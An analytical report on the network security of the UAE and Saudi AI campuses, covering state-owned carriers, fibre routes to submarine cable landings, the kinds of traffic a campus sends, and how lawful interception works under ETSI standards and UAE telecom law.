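# State-owned telecom carriers, lawful interception and network security at Gulf AI campuses

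## What a Gulf AI campus sends over the network, and who might want it

An AI campus is a site, or a group of linked sites, where data centres train or run AI models. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are both building large ones, mostly with American chips and partly for American customers. Data travels to and from a campus over optical fibre, through exchanges where networks meet and landing stations where submarine cables come ashore. State-owned carriers, meaning licensed telecom operators in which the host government holds a controlling or large stake, run most of that route. They must also help the government's security agencies copy communications, which is called lawful interception.

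Most countries ask something similar of their carriers, but the Gulf campuses stand out for what their fibre will carry. A tenant, the company whose models and data run on a campus, places some of its most valuable files and its customers' conversations at the far end of a network that another government largely controls. How much this exposes depends on what the traffic contains, how the network packages it and who can look at it.

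### The campuses

Developers measure campuses by electrical power, which limits how many chips a site can run. The UAE's main project, the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The two countries' presidents unveiled its first gigawatt in May 2025, with the Emirati AI company G42 leading the consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 builds this first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website. Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco supplies networking and security, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner.

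Outsiders can't easily tell whether the first 200 megawatts are running yet. The National (2025) reported that Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, promised them for the third quarter of 2026. The research group Epoch AI's entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), updated on 18 November, still lists the site as under construction with no power in use. Epoch AI projects 200 megawatts for December and the full gigawatt for early 2028, but its newest satellite picture is a year old, so it estimated the December date from the pace of building. At least some chips are in the country. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes the ambassador confirming a first Nvidia delivery in May 2026. The embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) gives a larger figure of 500 megawatts online by the end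 of the year, but for the whole campus, not Stargate UAE alone.

Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips that OpenAI will use, which would mean OpenAI rents both the machines and the building from G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that G42 executives have held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. A sale would loosen the state's hold on the company building the campus, but the fibre outside the campus would stay with the same carriers.

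Saudi Arabia has given its campuses to Humain, a company that the kingdom's Public Investment Fund established in May 2025 and owns. Hancock gives its targets as 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, while the entire kingdom had 467 megawatts of data-centre capacity in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported that Humain broke ground first in Riyadh and Dammam, with up to 100 megawatts planned at each for the second quarter of 2026. AMD chips on Cisco networking were serving Humain's customers inside and outside the kingdom by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

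Much of the rest is still planned or under construction. Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building 100 megawatts at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. This is part of a 360-megawatt first phase described in NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026), and MEED expects the 100 megawatts in 2028. In September Humain chose a contractor for the groundworks and utilities of a 6-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). In October it sought a contractor for a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, with an option to double the capacity, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Humain also has agreements with center3, the cable and data-centre arm of the Saudi carrier stc.

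Foreign tenants are central to these plans. Elon Musk's AI company xAI signed for a 500-megawatt data centre, and Amazon and Nvidia agreed with Humain to put 150,000 chips in a Riyadh "AI Zone", Fortune (2025) reported. The AI cloud provider Nebius has a preliminary deal for up to half of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. In October 2026 Humain added 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

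### The attacks of 2026 and the new plan

After the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours. Drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) relays Amazon's account of structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. The disruption looked local at first, but by mid-April *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) described regional and global effects, which arose because the usual cloud redundancy failed when several sites went down together. On 30 April, Amazon warned that restoring its operations in both countries would take months (*Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, Arab News, 2026).

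The same month, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the location, near Al Dhafra Air Base, was correct; it had not been public. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report that The Straits Times ran in September, draws on six people familiar with the project. Four of them said the single campus of 10 square miles would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with added protection against air attack. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close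 the government was to a final design.

Splitting the campus into separate sites matters more for network security than the blast-resistant concrete, because traffic that would have stayed inside one fence would instead cross the country on long-distance fibre. Chan describes Amazon's regions as having at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another and connected by very fast links. AI sites that share a training run would need links of that kind, probably with more capacity.

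### What crosses the fence

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training. Anyone who copies them can run the model, and nothing else on the list is as secret for its size. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, but the weights of a model with one trillion parameters, for example, would fill 2 terabytes at two bytes each, and perhaps half that or less at lower precision. A tenant that uses a Gulf campus only to serve customers must still send the weights in, and send them again with each new version.

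Training data is bulkier and generally less sensitive. Fifteen trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) are roughly 60 terabytes of text, and video datasets can be thousands of times larger. Much of the training data may come from the public web, but how it is selected and filtered is a trade secret. A hospital or oil company that adapts a model with its own records sends far more private data.

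A campus that trains models also produces checkpoints, snapshots that let a run resume after a failure. A checkpoint often stores the weights at higher precision, together with running averages that the training method needs. At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model takes up 12 terabytes. Checkpoints need the same secrecy as finished weights. Most stay on local storage, but some leave the campus when the tenant keeps a backup elsewhere or moves the run.

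Synchronisation is by far the heaviest flow, if it happens at all. When two sites train one model together, each computes a correction for every parameter, and the sites then combine their corrections. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, one exchange moves 2 terabytes each way. An exchange every twenty seconds would need a continuous 800 gigabits per second in each direction. Engineers can cut this sharply by compressing the corrections or by letting each site train for longer between exchanges. The corrections are also secret, since someone who had the starting weights and every update could in principle reconstruct the trained model.

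Customers' prompts and the models' answers are tiny compared with the model weights. A thousand-word prompt takes about 6 kilobytes and an answer half as long takes 3, so a hundred million such exchanges a day would amount to 900 gigabytes, less than half of one copy of the weights. Services usually send an answer a few letters at a time, each piece with its own addressing, which can multiply the volume many times. Images and audio add more. The sensitivity of the conversations varies with the customer. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in late 2026 with government bodies, sovereign investors and energy companies. The host state has strong reason to protect those customers' conversations, but less reason to protect those of foreigners. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the site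 could serve people up to 2,000 miles away, as many as half the world's population.

Administrators' traffic, which consists of logins, commands and software updates, is smaller still. But a stolen administrator credential of a few hundred bytes may give an attacker access to everything described above.

Telemetry, the stream of measurements that machines report about themselves, can reach gigabytes or terabytes a day, depending on how much detail the operator keeps. Records of which customer ran which job are more revealing than temperature readings. Some of this data will go to others besides the tenant. Cisco is to supply monitoring as well as networking for Stargate UAE, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco to join Stargate UAE consortium as a preferred tech partner*. G42 is also testing a system that gives US partners a real-time view of American chips in the country and, by the UAE Embassy's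 description, tracks every workload and token on the cluster. Such a feed reassures Washington about smuggling and misuse, but it also records the campus's activity in detail and must be sent off the campus to be useful.

### One prompt, layer by layer

Suppose a pharmacist in Mumbai, about 1,200 miles from Abu Dhabi, asks a model at Stargate UAE about a patient's medicines. The question passes through four layers of packaging, and each leaves different information visible.

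The first is the encrypted session. The pharmacist's browser and the service's server agree on secret keys, normally with a protocol called TLS, and the browser scrambles the question before sending it. Someone on the route without the keys can't read the question, but can see how long the scrambled text is, when it passed and often the name of the website, which appears in the opening exchange.

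The computer then cuts the scrambled text into pieces of about 1,400 bytes and puts each in an IP packet. A thousand-word prompt fills about five packets. Each packet has a header with the internet addresses of the sender and receiver, and routers along the way have to read it to forward the packet.

Each packet travels inside an Ethernet frame, whose header holds only the address of the next device on the line. A router strips off the frame, checks the packet's destination and wraps the packet in a new frame for the next hop. Carriers and tenants can also encrypt at this level. Link encryption scrambles whole packets, including their addresses, on the stretch between two devices.

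At the lowest layer, a transponder turns the frames into light on one wavelength. A single fibre carries dozens of wavelengths, each with hundreds of gigabits per second. The pharmacist's five packets occupy a 400-gigabit wavelength for less than a fifth of a microsecond. Someone who diverts a little of that light near the beach gets every layer at once, along with everyone else's data on the fibre, and then has to sort the traffic.

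On the Emirati side, a landing station transfers the signal to land networks, which carry it to the campus. A gateway there decrypts the session and forwards the question to a server that holds the model's weights. Many services also decrypt the question at a machine closer to the user and encrypt it again for the rest of the trip, which adds one more place where it exists in plain text.

### Four harms and three observers

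Someone on that path could read the content, such as the pharmacist's question or a copy of the model weights being sent to the campus. They would need either the encryption keys or access to a point where the data is unencrypted.

Metadata records who communicates with whom, when, how much and from where, and an observer can learn from it without breaking encryption. If a ministry's IP address suddenly starts contacting the campus all night, that suggests a crisis or a deadline. If two terabytes arrive from California and the same amount then goes out to each of three other sites, the data looks very much like a new model.

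A more active attacker could alter traffic or impersonate one end of the connection. Altering a properly encrypted session only breaks it, so the attacker would gain more by posing as the server, collecting the user's question and passing it on to the real server. Doing the same to an administrator could capture their login.

Cutting or slowing traffic requires no encryption keys or special skill. Amazon's customers lost service in March because drones damaged buildings, but a carrier could make a campus unreachable by disabling a few ports. The chips inside would keep running, but customers couldn't use them.

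The obvious candidate to intercept a campus's traffic is the carrier, acting for the host state. It owns the equipment, knows which circuit belongs to which customer and can carry out a government order without breaking into anything. However, it can see only the traffic that crosses its own network.

The host state can also act without the carrier. Its agencies might tap a cable duct, recruit a technician or pressure the company that owns the building. Without the carrier's circuit maps, they would have to find the right fibre themselves, but any promise the carrier had made to a tenant would offer no protection.

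A third state that has broken into the carrier can use whatever systems it has reached, perhaps including those that serve lawful interception, without the carrier or the host government knowing. Because it has to stay hidden, copying traffic is more attractive than cutting it off, at least until a war.

The UAE has a good deal to lose from spying on its tenants. Hancock notes that a US export designation lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, and a scandal over stolen weights would put any renewal at risk. That risk deters the UAE most from actions a tenant would notice, such as an outage or a forged login, and much less from passive copying, which may leave no trace at the tenant's end. A third state inside the carrier has no such deal to protect, and an exposed theft would damage the Gulf host's standing with Washington before anyone had worked out who was responsible.

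## The route from the campus to the submarine cable, and who owns it

Data that leaves an AI campus in Abu Dhabi for another continent usually has to cross the country first. Most of the UAE's submarine cables come ashore on the east coast, about 200 kilometres away. The ducts, rooms and fibre on the way belong mostly to two licensed carriers, Etisalat and du, and one government fund holds a majority of both. (Etisalat has traded as e& in recent years, and in October 2026 it said it would continue under its old name.)

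### From the server hall to the sea

Fibre enters a data centre through underground ducts, normally at two or more points on different sides of the building, so that one digging accident can't disconnect it. Each duct leads to a locked room where the carriers' fibres end on a panel, and short patch cables join them to the tenant's equipment. The building's owner, which at Stargate UAE is probably G42, decides who gets a key. Carrier technicians either have their own badge or come in with an escort. Nearly all the data the building exchanges with the outside passes through these few rooms, and someone who copied the optical signal there would not have to separate it from other customers' traffic.

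The fibre runs from the campus fence under roads to the carrier's nearest exchange, usually a few kilometres away and sometimes tens. The carrier owns the ducts and manholes, and its crews and contractors can open them. A tenant can lease dark fibre, which is installed fibre that the customer lights with its own lasers and other equipment, but that fibre still runs through the carrier's ducts. Some fibre belongs to utilities. Etisalat's partnership with InfraX, an arm of Dubai's state-controlled electricity and water company, includes expanding the fibre backbone, according to e&'s *Corporate Governance Report 2025*.

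The carrier owns the exchange building, the routers and the optical switches. Its staff hold the keys, and its records show which port serves which customer. The campus's traffic there passes through the same room as traffic from banks, ministries and households. The exchange is also a convenient place to attach interception equipment.

From the exchange, the route continues over the national backbone. Etisalat is installing new equipment from the American manufacturer Ciena that carries up to 1.6 terabits per second on a single wavelength, mainly for cloud companies and data centres, according to tbreak's *e& UAE deploys Ciena DWDM network*. At that speed, the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would cross the country in ten seconds. Amplifiers in roadside huts, which also belong to the carrier, boost the light about every 80 kilometres. The Ciena system includes software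 that shows the operator the network from end to end and automates much of its control. An engineer with the right login, or an intruder who has stolen it, can remotely send a wavelength down a different fibre.

The armoured sea cable comes ashore at the beach manhole, a concrete chamber where technicians splice it to a lighter land cable. The land cable runs to the landing station, which may be a few hundred metres or several kilometres inland. At the station, terminal equipment combines the outgoing wavelengths and separates the incoming ones. The power feed applies thousands of volts to a conductor in the cable to run the amplifiers on the seabed. The cross-connect, a panel of patch cables, joins the sea fibres to the carriers' land fibres.

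The company that operates the station, called the landing party, usually holds the local permits and controls access to the building, even when a foreign consortium owns the cable. On some newer cables, each owner of a fibre pair (one fibre for each direction) installs its own terminal equipment, sometimes in a data centre further inland, and the station only supplies power and passes the light along. The landing party then doesn't need to handle the owner's signals, though the fibre still runs through its building. The whole cable's traffic passes through the station, far more than enters or leaves the campus, and most of it has nothing to do with AI.

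At sea, a consortium, a cloud company or a single carrier owns the cable, which runs for thousands of kilometres outside any locked facility. On land, the data passes through the same kinds of facilities as before, in reverse order. If the cable lands in Mumbai, the landing station, backbone and exchange belong to Indian companies and fall under Indian interception law. A tenant that has examined the Emirati half of the route still has to examine the other half in the same way.

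### Who owns the carriers

The Emirates Investment Authority, the federal government's sovereign fund, owns 60% of Etisalat (e&) and appoints seven of its eleven directors, while the other shareholders elect four. The company classes five directors as independent, but all five are government appointees.

Two of the seven directors also hold positions in Abu Dhabi's AI companies. Jassem Alzaabi, Etisalat's chairman, heads the emirate's finance department and sits on the board of MGX, the emirate's AI investment company. Mansoor Almansoori chairs Core42, the G42 group's cloud-computing company. Etisalat owned 40% of the data-centre company Khazna until March 2025, when it completed a $2.2 billion sale under an agreement with G42 and Khazna. Almansoori's two roles are a drawback for a tenant that wants some distance between its landlord and its carrier, although directors don't handle circuits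 and the chairman of Core42 has good reason to want foreign customers to trust the network.

du is the challenger. du puts its share of the fixed market at 33.9% for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves Etisalat with about two thirds. The Emirates Investment Authority holds just over half of du as well. In September 2025, du (2025) announced that a subsidiary of Mubadala would sell up to 342 million shares to the public, about 7.5% of the company. The sale reduced the state's total holding but left the authority's majority alone. The chairman of the authority is Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice-president and the president's brother. Under Article 26 of the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (3) of 2003 Regulating Telecommunications* (2003), the authority normally represents the government in every telecom company where the state has a share. A tenant that buys one circuit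 from Etisalat and another from du therefore gets protection against a broken fibre or a failed router, but it gets very little against a decision by the government.

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which builds the campuses, and controls stc, the country's largest carrier, which connects them. The fund sold 2% of stc in late 2024 and kept 62%, enough to choose most of the board.

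The largest shareholder in Mobily, the second Saudi carrier, is Etisalat, with about 28%. A Humain tenant who chose Mobily to avoid the Public Investment Fund would be using a carrier in which the Emirati state has a large indirect interest, and Mobily would still have to obey Saudi law. The Qatari state holds a majority of Ooredoo, which is building two of the region's new routes.

### Why a tenant can't bring its own carrier

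If an American company wants an American carrier to bring fibre all the way to its servers in Abu Dhabi, the carrier needs a licence or an exemption under Article 31 of the UAE's telecom law. The article covers any company that operates a public network or provides telecom services to subscribers. Article 37(1) applies the licence requirement to anyone who serves customers over a public network, including government bodies. The law defines telecom services to include local and international leased circuits, so a foreign carrier can't avoid the rule by selling a private line instead of internet access. Under Article 71, operating without a licence is punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine of 50,000 to 1 million dirhams (about $14,000 to $272,000), or both.

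The foreign carrier can still sell OpenAI a circuit from California to Abu Dhabi, but it has to buy the Emirati stretch from Etisalat or du. An application for its own licence would probably fail. Article 28 restricts licences to companies that the government's licensing committee decided to set up, and Article 34 rules out appeals against a refusal. Article 52 also lets licensed operators run their cables through public land free of charge, while a company without a licence would have to negotiate for every road crossing.

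The law mentions exemptions, so the government could let a campus operator run its own fibre to the coast. Separate rules cover networks that serve only their owner.

The regulator renewed both carriers' public licences for twenty years, from 9 August 2026 to 8 August 2046, according to MEA Tech Watch's *UAE renews e& and du telecom licences through 2046*. The renewed licences put more weight on staying online, requiring Etisalat and du to spread their international connections across several land systems and submarine cables, reduce single points of failure, and regularly test their disaster recovery. The carriers must also train Emirati staff who can run and restore the networks in an emergency. These duties should make a campus harder to cut off by accident or attack. They do much less to address a tenant's concerns about who can read its traffic, and the local staff who can restore the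 networks are also the people who know best how to access them.

In August 2026 the regulator gave Starlink, a satellite company that doesn't depend on the two carriers' cables, a ten-year licence to serve businesses, government bodies and households. Tanner reports in *Starlink gets ten-year licence to operate in the UAE* that the service must still meet the country's security requirements. A satellite link is too slow to replace an AI campus's fibre. At 400 megabits per second, for example, sending 2 terabytes would take eleven hours. But it would be fast enough for administrators to log in, and could let them keep control of a site when the fibre was down.

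Saudi Arabia has more licensed carriers but a similar rule. Under Article 5(1) of the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers' *Law of Telecommunications and Information Technology* (2022), a company needs a licence before it provides telecom services to the public or offers infrastructure for public networks. The regulator may also require a licence or registration for a private network, and it decides when that network needs approval to connect to a public one. Buying a carrier would also require permission, because under Article 20 anyone who wants 5% or more of a licensed provider must first get approval from the regulator's board.

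### Contracts that tie the AI companies to the carriers

In Saudi Arabia the choice of carrier has largely followed ownership. In 2025 Humain signed a framework agreement under which stc's subsidiary center3 connects Humain's sites within the kingdom and abroad, according to TelecomTV's *STC unit lands major AI infrastructure connectivity deal*. Such an agreement sets general terms, under which the two companies then order particular circuits. It doesn't by itself stop Humain from also buying from Mobily.

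stc group then announced a joint venture in which center3 and Humain will build and run data centres for up to 1 gigawatt of AI computing, starting with up to 250 megawatts. Humain will own 51% and center3 49%. At these sites stc, center3's parent, would part-own the building as well as supply the fibre. The separation between the company that controls the building entrance and the one that controls the cable would mostly disappear. A foreign tenant could ask for its own locked room and cameras, but it would be asking a company with an interest in both the building and the cable.

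Etisalat sells AI computing and network connections as one package. In July 2026 it introduced a service that gives Emirati businesses and government bodies access to Core42's chips over Etisalat's own dedicated links (Tanner, *e& UAE and Core42 to deliver GPU platform for sovereign AI compute*).

Etisalat's chief executive, Masood M. Sharif Mahmood, told Al Bayan in *«اتصالات».. نصف قرن من الريادة وانطلاقة نحو اقتصاد الذكاء الاصطناعي السيادي* (2026) that he wants the company to have about 200 megawatts of AI-ready data centres by 2031, seven times the 2026 level. He also wants it to coordinate other companies' models and chips through a platform called etisalat AIO, with one contract and one identity for each customer. In his account, sovereignty means keeping data inside the country and also controlling where data and requests go, who has which permissions, and where the models run.

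An ordinary carrier sees only encrypted packets between two addresses, but one that also logs the customer in and chooses the model for each request knows who is asking and which service they use. It might also be able to read the request, depending on where the platform decrypts it. Mahmood also mentioned private and fully disconnected installations, offered with Core42, which would suit a cautious ministry. These arrangements affect customers who reach AI models through the carrier's platform, but they don't give Etisalat a view into OpenAI's service at Stargate UAE.

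### Where the cables land

About 20 submarine cable systems land in the UAE, according to Data Center Dynamics. Etisalat manages most of them, and most come ashore at Fujairah. Kalba, a few kilometres to the south, is the newer landing point. Both towns face the Gulf of Oman, so a ship can reach them from India without passing through the Strait of Hormuz. The concentration of cables at Fujairah lets carriers move traffic between cables within a small area, but it also means that much of what the UAE sends abroad passes through one town.

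| Route | Where it meets the Gulf states | Who lands or builds it there | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Africa | Kalba, UAE | Etisalat | Ashore by February 2026 |
| SING | Kalba, UAE; Muscat, Oman | du in the UAE | Planned for 2030 |
| FIG | UAE, Qatar, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iraq, Oman | du in the UAE; Ooredoo leads the project | Planned for late 2027 |
| Al Khaleej | UAE, Bahrain, Oman, Qatar | Etisalat in the UAE | Planned for mid-2026 |
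| SONIC (overland) | Jeddah to Riyadh and Oman | stc and Ooredoo | Planned for early 2027 |

The 2Africa cable is 45,000 kilometres long and links 33 countries. Its Emirati end connects to Etisalat's SmartHub data centre, according to Semafor's *Gulf expands data connectivity with new subsea cable system* (2026). Meta is its best-known owner, but the cable enters the country through a state-owned carrier. The section linking the Gulf states with Pakistan and India is incomplete. The contractor reportedly suspended work in the Persian Gulf in 2026 because its ships were no longer safe, according to Converge Digest (2026).

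The SING (Singapore-India-Gulf) cable belongs to the Cyprus-based developer Datawave, in which the American investment firm Cerberus is taking a majority stake. It will link du's station at Kalba with Muscat, Mumbai, Chennai, Malaysia and Singapore (MEA Tech Watch, *du partners with Datawave to land SING submarine cable in UAE*). It will have 16 fibre pairs, each with a capacity of at least 18 terabits per second. A tenant that leased a whole pair would have nearly as much capacity to India as Etisalat's current international total.

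Fibre in the Gulf (FIG) is a loop of 24 fibre pairs with a capacity of up to 720 terabits per second. Ooredoo is investing more than $500 million in it, but cable-laying ships couldn't enter the Strait of Hormuz as of August 2026, according to Hancock (2026) in *The Gulf's AI boom is driving the race to control the data*. The Bahraini carrier Batelco owns all of the Al Khaleej cable and has made Etisalat its exclusive landing party in the UAE. Etisalat and du have so far kept control of cable landings in the UAE, even when another carrier owns the cable.

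Jeddah is Saudi Arabia's main gateway to the Red Sea cables. SONIC, the overland route from Jeddah, is 1,931 kilometres long and crosses Saudi Arabia's southeastern border with Oman. It connects the data-centre clusters in Riyadh and Muscat, so traffic can cross Arabia without passing through the Red Sea's southern strait or Hormuz. stc is also investing $800 million in SilkLink, a fibre network across Syria to the Mediterranean. An Iraqi-Emirati consortium, which Hancock calls private, plans WorldLink, which would run from the UAE by sea to Iraq and then overland to Turkey. The consortium would still need a licence in the UAE or an arrangement with a company that has one. Land routes increase the number of states that could observe the traffic, and a cable through Syria or Iraq has huts and manholes that a tenant's security staff can't easily reach.

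### The 500-terabit plan

In October 2026 Etisalat announced that it would raise its international capacity from 20 terabits per second to more than 500 by 2030, partly to serve the UAE's AI campuses, according to WebWire's *etisalat launches project to expand digital infrastructure*. Mahmood's interview gives the same target for 2031. Twenty terabits per second is small for a country that wants to run AI for half the world. If two sites, one of them abroad, trained a model together at 800 gigabits per second, they would use 4% of Etisalat's current international capacity. Video, backups and cloud companies' own traffic can also take up a lot of capacity.

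Etisalat would probably need capacity on several new cables to reach 500, which makes their ownership more important. *UAE targets 25-fold increase in global digital connectivity by 2030* (Rasheed, 2026) quotes the chairman, Alzaabi, on "ensuring full ownership of that infrastructure", meaning the infrastructure the country needs. The remark doesn't appear in the company's English release, where he spoke of scale and the country's "digital sovereignty". Etisalat can't own all of a shared cable such as 2Africa, so he may have meant the landing stations, the land network, or fibre pairs within the cables. Owning any of these would keep Etisalat between the campus and the sea, so a tenant who wants to own its route should expect resistance in the negotiation.

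### Who connects Stargate UAE

The partners in Stargate UAE have named the suppliers of the chips and networking equipment. They seem to have said less about the fibre outside the campus, and a search of news coverage in December 2026 did not find a carrier named. Etisalat's announcement of the 500-terabit plan refers to AI campuses in general and doesn't mention Stargate.

By law, the campus's outside links run over Etisalat, du or both, unless it has an exemption or a private network of its own. A site this size would normally buy from two carriers and bring the fibre in along separate routes, so it most likely uses both. A tenant would also need to know whether its traffic has its own fibres or shares wavelengths with other customers, which landing stations it uses, and who may enter the rooms where the cables come in. OpenAI and Oracle presumably have these details in their contracts,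 but they have good reason not to publish them, given Iran's threat against the site.

### What happens when the campus splits

If the UAE spreads its campus over several sites 50 kilometres apart, the easiest way for the operator to connect them is through ducts that Etisalat or du already has under public land. Digging its own trench, as it could between buildings on a single site, would be harder.

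If five sites trained a trillion-parameter model together and exchanged updates around a ring every twenty seconds, each site would send its neighbour about 3.2 terabytes per exchange. Each of the five links would then carry 1.3 terabits per second, which is most of the capacity of one of Etisalat's new wavelengths. Compression could reduce this traffic, and traffic between the sites would be modest if each served its own customers with its own copy of the model.

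The mix of traffic would change even then. Each site would need its own copy of every new version of the weights. Backups that used to go to the next building would go to another city, as would many administrator logins. Engineers often leave traffic inside a data centre unencrypted, because encryption slows it down and only their own staff can reach the cables. If the traffic runs over a carrier's fibre, the carrier's staff can reach it too.

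## How lawful interception works, and what Gulf law requires of carriers

A carrier that owns the fibre outside a campus can copy what passes through it. Interception law determines when the carrier must do so, who can give the order, and whether anyone outside the government can check. The equipment is similar in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh, London and New York because manufacturers build it to the same standards, but the laws differ much more, and Gulf governments seem not to publish some of the most important documents.

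### The standard design

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and 3GPP, the international partnership that defines mobile networks, write most of the technical standards for lawful interception. Their design keeps the agency requesting an interception outside the carrier's network. The agency sends an order, in many countries a warrant from a judge or minister, to the carrier's administration function, a system that only a few employees can use. These employees check that the order is valid, then enter the dates and the target, which may be a phone number, an internet account or a circuit.

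The administration function instructs the network equipment that handles the target's traffic to copy it. The equipment still forwards the original, so the target shouldn't notice anything. It sends the copy to a mediation function, where software converts it from the manufacturer's format into the standard one, labels it with the order's reference number and the time, and forwards it to the agency's monitoring centre.

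ETSI divides the connection between carrier and agency into three handover interfaces. HI1 carries orders and confirmations. HI2 carries metadata, including the cell that a mobile phone is using, and HI3 carries content. Because metadata and content travel separately, a carrier can fulfil an order for call records without giving the agency the content of the calls.

With this design, the carrier has a record of every interception, which an inspector can compare with the orders. The design also puts the list of the state's targets in one place, which makes the administration function very attractive to a foreign intruder.

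### Direct access

In some countries the agency connects to the network itself, which is called direct access. The carrier provides a feed, a room and electricity, and the agency chooses its targets from its own terminal. Russia's system, SORM, is the best-known example. The carrier doesn't see which traffic the agency takes, so it can't refuse an order that looks improper, count the orders or tell a customer about them. A contract clause that obliges the carrier to report any interception of a tenant's circuits is therefore useless under direct access.

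The same equipment can support interception run by the carrier or direct access by an agency. A standard installation gives an agency direct access if its staff, rather than the carrier's, operate the administration function. An outsider therefore learns little about which arrangement is in use from a carrier's purchase of ETSI-compliant equipment. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have explained publicly which one its agencies use.

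### One order against a campus circuit

Suppose an Emirati agency orders Etisalat to copy, for thirty days, all traffic on a 400-gigabit wavelength that a tenant leases from its campus to the Fujairah landing station. The order has to identify the circuit by its number in Etisalat's records, since a leased line has no phone number or login.

A carrier's switches and routers usually have built-in software for copying phone calls and home internet traffic. A leased wavelength bypasses them, and the optical equipment forwards its light without reading the packets. To intercept it, Etisalat would probably have to divert some of the light at an exchange, or set its equipment to send a duplicate, and then add a receiver that turns the light back into packets. An engineer would have to do this by hand, so a few more people would know about it.

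A full 400-gigabit wavelength carries 180 terabytes an hour in each direction. To receive all of it, the agency would need a line with as much capacity as the tenant's and an enormous amount of storage. It would more likely ask for only the packets to or from certain addresses, such as those of one customer. Model weights would be easier to store, because a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, which would pass in 40 seconds.

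The agency receives files, prompts and administrators' commands in readable form if the tenant sends them unencrypted. If the tenant encrypts each session with TLS, the agency can't read the content but still gets the packet headers, which are the main source of HI2 metadata on a leased line.

If the tenant's own devices encrypt the whole link, the agency can no longer pick out one customer's traffic, because the customers' addresses are encrypted too. It would have to store everything, up to 180 terabytes of encrypted data an hour, or give up on the content and track only changes in traffic volume, which some link encryption also hides.

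If Etisalat sells the encryption together with the circuit and holds the keys, it could decrypt the intercepted copy before delivering it. A tenant that wants protection from its carrier therefore has to run the encryption itself.

An agency that can't read the traffic on the circuit can still order the tenant to hand over the data, though the tenant would then know that the agency was interested.

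### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's telecom law contains no clause that plainly requires carriers to install interception equipment. The duty has to come from other documents, which the law gives the regulator ample power to issue.

Article 3(3) of the UAE's telecom law, under which a High Committee could issue directives to the sector in the interest of national security, has been repealed, and the committee no longer exists. The UAE government's online text still includes the article. However, the Ministry of Justice's version, the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree Law No. 3* (2003), records that a 2008 decree-law abolished Articles 2 to 5. The UAE regulator's translation, the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority's *Federal Law by Decree No. 3 of 2003* (2003), also lists them as repealed.

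The power remains in Article 10(a)(3), which the same 2008 decree-law amended. With the Cabinet's approval, the regulator's board can issue general directives or instructions that national security or international relations require. The law doesn't require the board to publish them. The regulator's English translation says "directives", the Ministry of Justice's says "recommendations" and the government portal's says "guidelines", but the Arabic text prevails over all three. The difference may not matter much in practice, because all three translations also include "instructions". Under Article 79 BIS (2), the board can fine a carrier up to 10 million dirhams (about $2.7 million) each time it violates an instruction.

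Article 10(a)(3) covers general instructions, so it would suit an order that every carrier build a certain interception capability. It looks less suitable as authority to copy one tenant's circuit. The nearest rules on that in the telecom law are criminal offences. Article 72 BIS (2) punishes anyone who eavesdrops on phone calls without prior permission from the competent judicial authorities. The UAE's public prosecution is part of the judiciary, so prosecutors as well as judges can probably grant it.

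Article 72(2) protects the content of any telecom service, including a leased circuit carrying prompts or model weights. A carrier employee who illegally copies or discloses such content faces up to a year in prison, a fine of 50,000 to 1 million dirhams, or both. But the offence depends on the word "illegally", and the article doesn't mention a court, so an employee who copies a tenant's circuit under a valid instruction from the state presumably commits no offence. The telecom law thus requires judicial permission more clearly for intercepting a phone call than for copying traffic on the campus's main data link, although other Emirati laws may fill the gap.

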